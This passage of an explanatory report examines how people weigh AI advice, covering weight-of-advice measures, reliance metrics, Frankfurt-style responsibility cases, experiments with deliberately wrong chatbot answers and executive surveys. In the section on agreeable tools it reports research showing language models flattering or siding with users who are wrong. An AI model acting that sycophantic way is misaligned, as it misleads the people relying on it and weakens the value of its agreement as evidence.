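Many questions have numerical answers, and then a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Psychologists measure the movement as weight of advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose the manager estimates that closing Branch 7 would save £200,000 a year, the tool estimates £300,000, and she settles on £240,000. She has moved £40,000 of a possible £100,000, so the weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

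*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested good advice. So people take the source into account, but only somewhat. Averaging two independent, well-meant estimates usually improves accuracy, so Bailey and colleagues treat moving halfway as the rational use of advice. People typically move about 30 per cent of the way.

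*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that weight of advice can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the tool's figure were £202,000 and the manager rechecked her sums and settled on £206,000, her weight of advice would be 3, which is meaningless. Averages can also mislead. An average of 0.4 could come from ten managers who each move 40 per cent of the way, or from four who adopt the tool's figure outright and six who ignore it, and only the second group gives cause to worry about abdication. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies with a model that separates declining, adopting and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was relatively rare, but in some studies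 people declined advice more often than they compromised.

One experiment comes close to running the reversal test on a large group. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a performance-based bonus. They then showed each participant either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio, chosen at random, and let them revise their allocation. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios shows how much people's choices would have changed, on average, had they seen the other recommendation. It would be zero if the recommendation had no effect, and as large as the gap between the two recommendations if everyone copied the one they saw.

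On average, participants actually moved about 37 per cent of the distance from their first choice to the portfolio they saw. About 81 per cent revised their choice, and 95 per cent of those moved towards that portfolio, covering about half the distance to it. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference. Most people therefore kept a good deal of their first choice. But the amount of risk they ended up with still depended partly on which of two portfolios they saw, and revising brought no detectable improvement in their return relative to the risk they took.

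### Whether people move at the right times

Weight of advice does not distinguish good advice from bad. A person who moves 40 per cent of the way towards every piece of advice can get the same average score as one who adopts the sound advice and ignores the rest. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two rates that together tell these two people apart.

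Relative AI reliance is the share of cases where the person switched to the right answer, among those where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share where the person kept their answer, among those where their first answer was right and the AI was wrong. Both measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a person followed correct advice or would have given that answer anyway. For the same reason, Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

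Two hypothetical managers have each disagreed with the tool forty times about whether a branch would make a profit. For each manager, the tool was right twenty times and the manager was right the other twenty.

| | Northern manager | Southern manager |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the tool was right | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Switched when the tool was wrong | 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.85 |
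| Relative self-reliance | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Right in the end | 32 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

The two managers do about equally well when the tool's advice is good, with the southern manager slightly ahead. She switches almost regardless of whether the tool is right, but this is visible only when its advice is bad. With a better tool, the company might never notice. If the tool had been right in 36 of the 40 disagreements and both managers had kept the same habits, each would have finished with about 32 right answers.

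Schemmer and colleagues measured the two rates in 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.59 per cent and relative self-reliance 71.87 per cent. They took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it looks less impressive beside the first. These participants switched to the AI's answer in about 30 per cent of the cases where it was right and about 28 per cent of those where it was wrong, so they mostly kept their first answers whatever the advice. A second group also saw the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. They switched in 39 per cent of the cases where the AI was right and 31 per cent of those where it was wrong, a wider but still small gap.

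Reading the rates together also helps avoid mistaking more reliance for better judgment. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, as one would expect if they simply made the AI more persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

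A low rate of self-reliance does not prove abdication, however. The manager who is right 70 per cent of the time, and who sees only the verdicts of a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, should switch whenever they disagree. Her relative AI reliance would be 1 and her relative self-reliance 0, even though her reasoning was perfect. Schemmer and colleagues accept that when errors follow no pattern a person can detect, the best policy is always to follow the better judge. The two rates show whether someone can tell good advice from bad, but a person who can't may still have thought carefully about how far to trust the tool. To find out whether the manager had, one would have to give her a worse tool, let her learn that it is worse, and see whether she stops switching.

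Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticises the definition then in use, and the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds only limited research on whether the measures are valid across fields. Most participants so far have been members of the public doing short online tasks. An experiment listed in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of planned trials, is meant for people with at least a year of leadership responsibility. They answer short management cases, receive AI advice and may then revise their answers. By 15 August 2026, the experiment had recruited 94 of the 200 leaders it needed.

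### Frankfurt's idle backup

Both tests depend on what a person would have done in other circumstances, but Harry Frankfurt argued that this can be irrelevant to whether they are responsible. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) attacks the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. It describes a man, Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something and is then threatened with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Frankfurt considers three versions of Jones. The first is too stubborn to take notice of the threat. The second panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. The third takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but in fact acts on the reasons he already had. Frankfurt holds that the second Jones is not responsible for the action and the third is, even though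 neither would have defied the threat.

A recommendation is much milder than a threat, but the same three cases can arise among managers. Suppose three managers have each decided to close Branch 7 before opening a report that recommends closing it. The first would close it whatever the report said. The second forgets her own analysis and signs because of the report. The third would have given in if the report had named Branch 9, but she signs for the reasons she had that morning. The reversal test gives the second and third managers the same result because both would have closed Branch 9 if the report had recommended it, even though only the third acted on her own judgment. The first manager does best on the test, but she deserves no credit for that because she would have stuck to her decision regardless of what the report contained.

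Frankfurt then removes the alternative. A man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and will intervene, with a potion or hypnosis if necessary, if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided doing it, but Frankfurt thinks he is exactly as responsible as if Black had not been there. In the branch case, Black might be a regional director who wants to get rid of Branch 7 and will overrule any other choice. If the manager chooses Branch 7 after honest work, the decision is as much hers as it would have been without the director.

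Philosophers still dispute the example. One objection is that Jones keeps a small alternative, since he could have begun to decide otherwise and so prompted Black to intervene. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* gives Frankfurt's reply that this alternative comes before any decision and has no moral weight of its own. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues that the cases are incoherent, because they need a mechanism that could make an agent perform an action he cannot avoid, and nothing he could not avoid would count as his action. Neither objection helps the reversal test, because the manager who would have given in was free to close either branch, and the test still fails to distinguish her from the one who forgot her own analysis.

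The tests are still useful as evidence about the process that actually led to the decision, which is how Fischer and Ravizza use imagined alternatives in their account of responsiveness to reasons. If the manager wrote down her choice and her reasons before she opened the report, that record is evidence that the report did not produce them. The reversal result is also still relevant to her next decision. A manager who would have given in to any recommendation owns this closure, but if the tool revises its report on Monday, she may reverse it for no reason of her own.

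### Decisions without an answer key

Schemmer and colleagues' rates can be calculated only if someone knows the right answer, and the probability calculation requires a figure for the tool's reliability. On a question of value, such as how to weigh long service against high rent, the manager has neither.

Elga illustrates a similar difficulty with the example of Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann can't assess Beth's reliability on abortion without drawing on related moral questions, and she thinks Beth is wrong about most of those too. So Ann doesn't regard Beth as an equally good judge, and Elga's view allows her to keep her opinion. A manager who never changes her mind when a tool disagrees with her about loyalty to staff may therefore be reasonable, but the same habit would count against her on sales forecasts.

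But one can still look at why someone changed course. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the decision an AI recommends from the values it appeals to. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there shows care, and another recommended it because going is good for one's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

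Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. It got 40 per cent of the choices, against 31 per cent for the adviser that matched both their values and their decision and 29 per cent for the one that matched only their decision. This preference weakened when they picked advisers for new tasks, and the share who wanted no adviser rose from 12 per cent when it would only be consulted to 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire and did not record whether anyone changed their mind, so the study did not test whether people change course when an adviser disagrees. It does suggest that many people are willing to hear a contrary recommendation argued from values they hold.

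The disagreement test can be applied to questions of value by looking at whose standard led the person to change course. Suppose a manager plans to close Branch 7 and the tool recommends closing Branch 9 instead. She applies her own standard if she switches because she cares about the staff and the tool has pointed out that Branch 9's could all transfer to a nearby shop, while Branch 7's could not. If she switches because the report treats rent as decisive and she goes along with it, she is applying the tool's standard.

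### Shared errors and agreeable tools

Disagreement won't reveal a mistake that the manager and the tool both make. For example, if the accounts wrongly charge the regional delivery van to Branch 7, her assessment and the tool's output may both show that the branch is failing.

Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring than it seems. If a manager is right 70 per cent of the time, a tool is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right in 63 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 3 per cent. When they agree, they are therefore right about 95 per cent of the time (0.63/0.66). If the tool goes wrong only on branches where she does too, both are right in 70 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 10 per cent, so they are right 87.5 per cent of the time when they agree. The chance that their shared answer is wrong rises from about one in twenty to one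 in eight. Disagreement becomes more informative, because the tool is right whenever they differ.

Some tools agree because they have been given the user's opinion. *Tailored to you* cites a comparison in which advice from several language models flattered or sided with the person asking more than advice from people did. Park and colleagues cite research in which models agreed with users who were wrong, and other work showing that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. A manager who types "I'm leaning towards Branch 7, what do you think?" may get agreement from the model and then examine its reasoning less closely.

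Suppose the tool repeats her view half the time and otherwise gives its own verdict, with independent errors and 90 per cent accuracy. If it agrees with her, the probability that she is right is only 0.80, compared with 0.95 for a tool that never saw her view. If it always repeats her view, its agreement adds no information and the probability stays at 0.70. On these assumptions, a tool that contradicts her must be giving its own verdict, which is right with probability 0.79, as before. Sycophancy therefore makes disagreements rarer but no less informative, and she can restore the missing ones by not telling the tool her choice until it has answered.

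### Predicting one's own reaction

Asking the manager what she would have done is the easiest way to run the reversal test, but what people think of an AI's advice only roughly predicts how they act on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (*r* = 0.425), and self-reported reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed them.

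In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic, and their donations did not differ between the conditions. If asked how much the chatbot had influenced them, they might have given a misleading answer. The pension experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests the same. Participants who wrongly believed their own portfolio was better than the AI's revised it as much as everyone else, although less of their revision went in the AI's direction.

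The reversal test is much more trustworthy as an experiment than as an interview question. Researchers can randomly assign opposite recommendations across a large group, and a company could do something similar with one manager over dozens of stock orders or weekly forecasts. But branch closures are too rare for that, and once she has read one report, she can't read the opposite one with a fresh mind. Her own account of what she would have done is then weak evidence, especially if she thinks of herself as independent. A record of what she did when a tool contradicted her on a comparable decision is better evidence.

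## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

To test whether people check an AI tool's advice, researchers make an AI give wrong answers to questions whose right answers they know, and count how many people go along with it. They plant these errors because a manager who checks the tool's work and one who merely agrees with it reach different decisions only when the tool is wrong, and a good tool may not be wrong for months. Researchers also decide at random who sees which advice, so they can be fairly sure that the advice caused the difference in results.

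### Shaw and Nave's puzzles

Shaw and Nave tested their idea of cognitive surrender in three preregistered experiments, in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers. The puzzles came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

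Each person attempted seven puzzles and, in most conditions, could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation in both cases.

The first study had 359 participants in a university laboratory, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The others consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. The third study, described below, added a reward and feedback for some participants. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that people solved in the first and third studies, including puzzles on which they did not consult the chatbot.

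| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third study, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third study, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first study, people with the chatbot did 25 points better than the unaided group when it was right and 14 points worse when it was wrong (Shaw and Nave's summary rounds this to 15). They rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, against 65 per cent for the unaided group, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to be given more wrong answers were not detectably less confident.

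The figure of 79.8 per cent makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The unaided group got more than half the puzzles wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8 per cent of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. If it made no difference to the rest, then in roughly 14.3/52.8, or 27 per cent, of those consultations it led people to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right. Most of the others who followed it would have been wrong without it, though they may still have surrendered by accepting its answer without thinking.

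This also complicates the way Shaw and Nave count surrender. They classify every wrong answer that a person took from the chatbot as surrender, and every correct answer given against its advice as offloading. Across the three studies, that yields 73.2 per cent surrender, 19.7 per cent offloading and 7.1 per cent in which people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. But someone who worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree made the mistake herself, so she did not surrender. Without a record of people's first answers, nobody can distinguish her from someone who never tried.

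In the second study, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. People who used the chatbot at least twice also did worse under the limit, but they still solved 71.3 per cent of puzzles when it was right, compared with 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. The limit did not clearly make people more willing to follow wrong advice, which they followed about three-quarters of the time with or without it.

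Shaw and Nave expected money and feedback to make people more careful. In the third study, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group, and followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart. But when they asked the AI for advice and it was wrong, they still followed it more than half the time.

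The reward and feedback also made people better at the puzzles when they worked alone. With a wrong chatbot, they scored about 19 points lower than they did alone, while the other participants scored about 12 points lower. The unaided scores come from one puzzle per person, so the difference between 19 and 12 may mean little. But the comparison is no evidence that caring about the answer made wrong advice harmless.

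Across the three studies, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, were less likely to. These are correlations, and they were clearer in some studies than in others.

### Losing the option of not knowing

A manager who can't tell which branch to close can put off the decision. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still hold back when an AI offers an answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The questions suited the experiments because the language model almost always got them wrong.

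In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6 per cent of the time. In a replication, the rates were 44 and 3 per cent. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the rate fell from 35 per cent to 1 per cent. Among people with no money at stake, those without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and those with it got 9.2 per cent, so some people with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. In one experiment, their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 76 with AI and 30 without it.

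Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants ten cents for a right answer and took away ten cents for a wrong one, while declining to answer had no effect on their pay. These participants asked for advice less often and got more answers right. In the experiment that reminded them of the payment at every question, those with AI declined 8 per cent of the time instead of 2, but people paid the same way without AI declined 41 per cent of the time. This suggests that once a report names a branch, the manager may stop seeing "I don't know yet" as a choice, a loss that a count of right and wrong closures would miss.

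### Doctors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the design of a randomised trial of physicians in *Trust or Verify?*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Automation bias is an older term for relying too heavily on an automated system. The 44 participants worked in Pakistan and had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

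Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given only sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those also given planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Half the cases in the second group came with sound advice, so the loss on the other half was presumably larger, about 28 points if the errors did no harm elsewhere. The physicians had taken a course in evaluating AI output, but it did not protect them from bad output. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show that flawed advice was worse than none.

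A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 physicians. It used the same mix of three sound and three flawed recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the assessments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. They may have thought harder when they saw a warning, which would make the diagnosis more their own, or they may have deferred to three models instead of one, which would not.

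Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

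An experiment that recorded doctors' first answers suggests that they do not copy whatever an AI system shows them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. The experiment used the system's own errors rather than planted ones. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

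In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the system's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Those who switched because of a source had a reason, which is what the disagreement test is meant to detect, but it was a bad one. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random, so some physicians may have found the answer convincing first and then read the source generously. Unless they did, it would be wrong to say that the physicians who switched had abdicated the decision, because they weighed the evidence and made a mistake, as people can with decisions that are entirely their own.

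Experiments with planted errors also can't measure how often wrong advice does harm in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI that made only its natural mistakes. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Good tools give people few chances to be misled, and a tool's own mistakes may be easier to spot than ones an experimenter has chosen. A hospital might reasonably be pleased with these figures, but they are weaker evidence of how carefully the pathologists were checking, since almost any habit would have produced good results with an AI that was right about 98 per cent of the time.

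### Feeling responsible

People who follow an AI often feel that the answer is their own. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, one participant who had seen an AI's reasoning said, "I felt that the authorship was mine". The participant had treated the AI as confirmation that they were on the right track. One interview is weak evidence, but it fits two other studies, by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues, which measured higher confidence in people with access to wrong AI answers.

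Psychologists call the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions the sense of agency. *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control when they play a central part in what happens. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), participants who gave a computer an instruction felt agency over its first action but had no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome. When they thought about it, however, they judged that they had caused the outcome, provided that it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. Similarly, a manager who tells a tool to give notice on a branch's lease might not feel that she caused the closure when it happens, but might still correctly judge that she did.

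People don't necessarily make better decisions when they feel more responsible, either. Participants in *Don't blame me* (2026) supervised an automated system that offered them one, two, four or six possible actions. When they had a single action to accept or reject, they felt less responsible than with any of the longer lists, but they made better decisions. They rejected the single action in only 22 of 700 decisions. Presumably the system had already made much of the decision by narrowing the choice. If so, their lower sense of responsibility was fairly accurate.

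Saying that they accept responsibility may also have little effect on what people do. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a study of self-driving vehicles in which respondents generally said they accepted responsibility. However, their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. The study measured only intentions, but it gives a company little reason to be reassured when managers say they take full responsibility for what the tool recommends.

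In a registered experiment with managers by Wiles and colleagues, presenting an AI as an "employee" changed both oversight and perceived accountability, mainly in organisations that already treated AI that way. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that managers caught about 16 per cent fewer errors when they thought of the AI as an employee than when they thought of it as a tool. Wiles's explanation is that people read a chatbot's draft before sending it because their own name is at the bottom, but think of themselves as delegating when they use an AI employee. Managers checked a human employee's work more carefully than an AI employee's, so delegation alone does not explain why they caught fewer errors.

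Most of this research is about actions and their effects, and a manager can control both without having formed the decision herself. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that researchers should separately measure whether people experience a decision as originating with them. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will weaken this experience without changing people's sense of control over outcomes. Nobody has tested this prediction yet, and confirming it would show only how deciding feels.

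### Low stakes, reliable sources and habits

The puzzle experiments are open to the criticism that little depends on the answers. Someone who earns the same whether they answer that the ball costs 5 cents or 10 has little reason to work it out. Payment made people more careful in the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues, but it amounted to cents. The physicians' cases involved no real patients, and an experimenter could hardly plant errors in real patients' treatment. Evidence about high-stakes decisions therefore has to come from records of real ones, where nobody controls when the AI is wrong.

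The objection that it is rational to follow a usually reliable source is harder to dismiss, because Shaw and Nave's own figures support it. Their chatbot was right about half the time, while people working alone in the first study solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Someone who always copied the chatbot would therefore have done slightly better than the average person who never used it. With the reward and feedback, people solved 64.2 per cent alone and about 63 per cent with the chatbot available, so its help and harm roughly cancelled out.

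Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this objection does not apply to their experiments, because deferring to an AI that is nearly always wrong can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants did not know the AI was so unreliable. Whether trusting a source is reasonable depends on what a person has grounds to expect of it, and the better-known models they also tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly. A participant who was used to those models could have had decent grounds for believing a wrong answer about a turtle.

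The objection is much weaker when checking is easy. Anyone who gets the answer "10 cents" can add two prices and see that it's wrong, so trusting the chatbot saves a few seconds at most. About half of the people in the third study learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They still often accepted wrong answers, though seven puzzles gave them few chances to learn how unreliable the chatbot was. The manager, however, can't check a recommendation to close Branch 7 with one sum. If she follows a tool with a good record and it turns out to be wrong, the error alone doesn't show that she abdicated.

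Finally, a session with an unfamiliar chatbot may not reliably show how people behave after a year with the same tool. They might learn where it fails, or they might stop checking for errors. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their studies capture behavior at only one point in time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* infers cognitive surrender across a whole population from the results of large numbers of students, partly because the pattern varied with age and supervision. This inference concerns learning more than decisions.

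Habits may also depend on whether people see an AI's advice before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians and laypeople both deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Still, advice need not always come second. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

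*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, the trial in the AEA RCT Registry mentioned earlier for its slow recruitment, tests whether a little experience with AI advice changes how leaders respond to it. One group works through two management cases by answering, seeing AI advice and then revising, while the other group does those cases alone. In a third case, everyone answers first, sees the same pre-written advice and may revise. The main outcome is how far people move towards or away from that advice. A difference between the groups would show that even two earlier encounters affect how leaders respond, but not whether they were right to move. According to the registry, the organisers extended data collection to 1 September 2026 and the trial is now "completed", but no results had appeared by early October.

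## How managers and executives respond when AI contradicts them

Researchers have run few experiments on senior managers, but companies often survey them. Three recent surveys asked how business leaders weigh AI against their own judgment. Wakefield Research conducted one for the software company SAP in December 2024, which SAP reported in a press release, *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves*. Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, commissioned another from the agency 3Gem, which conducted it in the second half of 2025, according to CMOtech UK. The workplace research and media company Charter ran the most recent in August 2026, and *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) describes it.

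| Sponsor | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | 300 top executives of US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | 44 per cent would override a planned decision because of AI insights |
| Confluent | 200 UK owners, founders, chief executives and other top executives | 70 per cent second-guess their own judgment when AI conflicts with it |
| Charter | 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work, including 503 executives | 32.8 per cent of executives trust AI more than their own judgment |

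None of these results shows why leaders change course, which matters most in the disagreement test. They also show less about whether leaders change course than the percentages suggest.

### Changing a plan or letting AI change it

SAP has worded its 44 per cent finding in two ways. According to the press release, these executives "would override a decision they had already planned to make based on AI insights." According to *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), SAP's infographic about the same survey, they "would trust generative AI to override a decision they were planning to make." eWeek reported the second version.

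The press release's version fits the manager who switches from Branch 7 to Branch 9 because the tool's report shows a penalty in the lease. The infographic's version would also fit her if she were content to let the tool withdraw the notice on Branch 7's lease and give notice on Branch 9's without asking her. The decision would then be hers only if she had good grounds for letting the tool act alone.

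SAP's release does not include the question the executives were asked, so readers can't tell which of these they had in mind. The wording could well have affected their answers. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of 2,700 decision-makers for another software company, SAS. Three-quarters of them trusted generative AI in general, but only 66 per cent trusted agentic AI, which can act by itself.

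The other 56 per cent did not necessarily show good judgment either. An executive who would never change a plan because of something an AI tool pointed out would ignore the penalty in the lease. Some of them may have imagined a machine giving them orders, while some of the 44 per cent may have imagined it catching a mistake in time. In both cases, whether to change the plan should depend on what the tool has pointed out.

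According to the release, "another 38 percent" would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf. Business decisions include routine ones such as reordering printer paper, so this answer is not necessarily closer to abdication. The word "another" also leaves it unclear whether this group overlaps with the 44 per cent.

The survey was also small, with 300 interviews. SAP's infographic gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, but that would fit a sample of about 1,000. For 300 interviews, the usual formula gives about 5.7 points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300)). The true share among such executives could therefore easily be anywhere from 38 to 50 per cent, even if those who answered Wakefield's email invitation were typical.

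### Second-guessing

Confluent's survey comes closer to the disagreement test because one of its findings was about conflict with AI. Systems Digest's *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI* reports that 70 per cent of the leaders "second-guess their own judgement when it conflicts with AI recommendations." Leaders who second-guess themselves may still respond in different ways. The manager who planned to close Branch 7 might go back to the accounts and find that she was right, or find that she was wrong and change her mind. She might also feel uneasy for a minute and then do what the tool recommends.

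As the earlier calculation showed, it is reasonable for leaders to second-guess themselves somewhat when an AI tool disagrees, even if the tool is less reliable than they are. So the 30 per cent who don't may include the leaders who respond worst to disagreement, and some who know from experience that their tool is poor.

DIGIT quotes Confluent's researchers as finding that the more leaders rely on AI, the more they doubt the instincts that got them to the top. The survey asked 200 people only once whether they second-guess themselves, so it can't show that their confidence has fallen. It might show that heavy users doubt themselves more than light users, but that could be because leaders who were already unsure of themselves use AI more.

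It also isn't clear whether the 70 per cent is a share of all the leaders or only of those who use AI for decisions. DIGIT reports that 83 per cent of executives feel less stressed when AI backs them up, while Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* (2026) reports that 18 per cent don't use it for decisions. These figures add up to 101 per cent. Rounding could explain the extra point if every user felt less stressed, but more likely, some non-users answered the question about stress, or Confluent left non-users out of some of its percentages. If the 70 per cent covers only users, it is about 57 per cent of all the leaders.

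The survey's most quoted result is even vaguer. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 62 per cent of the leaders use AI to make most of their decisions. That could mean asking for a summary of a lease before deciding what to do about it, or adopting a recommendation without reading it. The survey also found that 47 per cent had used AI to decide whether to use AI, and 27 per cent used it for hiring and firing, so some of the uses were certainly serious.

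In Charter's survey, executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use AI outputs they doubted, according to Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report (quoted in Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). Executives were also more likely to say they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it (81 per cent, compared with 71 per cent of workers).

A manager who suspects that the tool has the wrong rent for Branch 7, but sends its analysis to the board anyway, has not surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense, because she looked at the output closely enough to find a problem. But if her doubt makes no difference to what she does, she is hardly more in charge of the decision than someone who never looked. A manager who sends the analysis with a note saying that the rent needs checking would also count as using an output she doubts. Batchelder doesn't give the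 percentages behind the ratio of 3.3, so the behavior it describes could be rare or common among executives.

Elliott's explanation is that executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. If so, the authority to decide does not guarantee the care that is supposed to come with it. The branch manager might check the rent because head office will blame her if it is wrong, while the executive above her accepts it without checking.

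### Trusting AI over oneself or one's colleagues

In Charter's survey, 32.8 per cent of executives, 34.8 per cent of managers and 16.3 per cent of workers who manage nobody said they trusted AI more than their own judgment. The two-point difference between executives and managers is well within the range of chance, although the headlines were about executives. The gap between people who manage others and people who don't is much too large to be due to chance.

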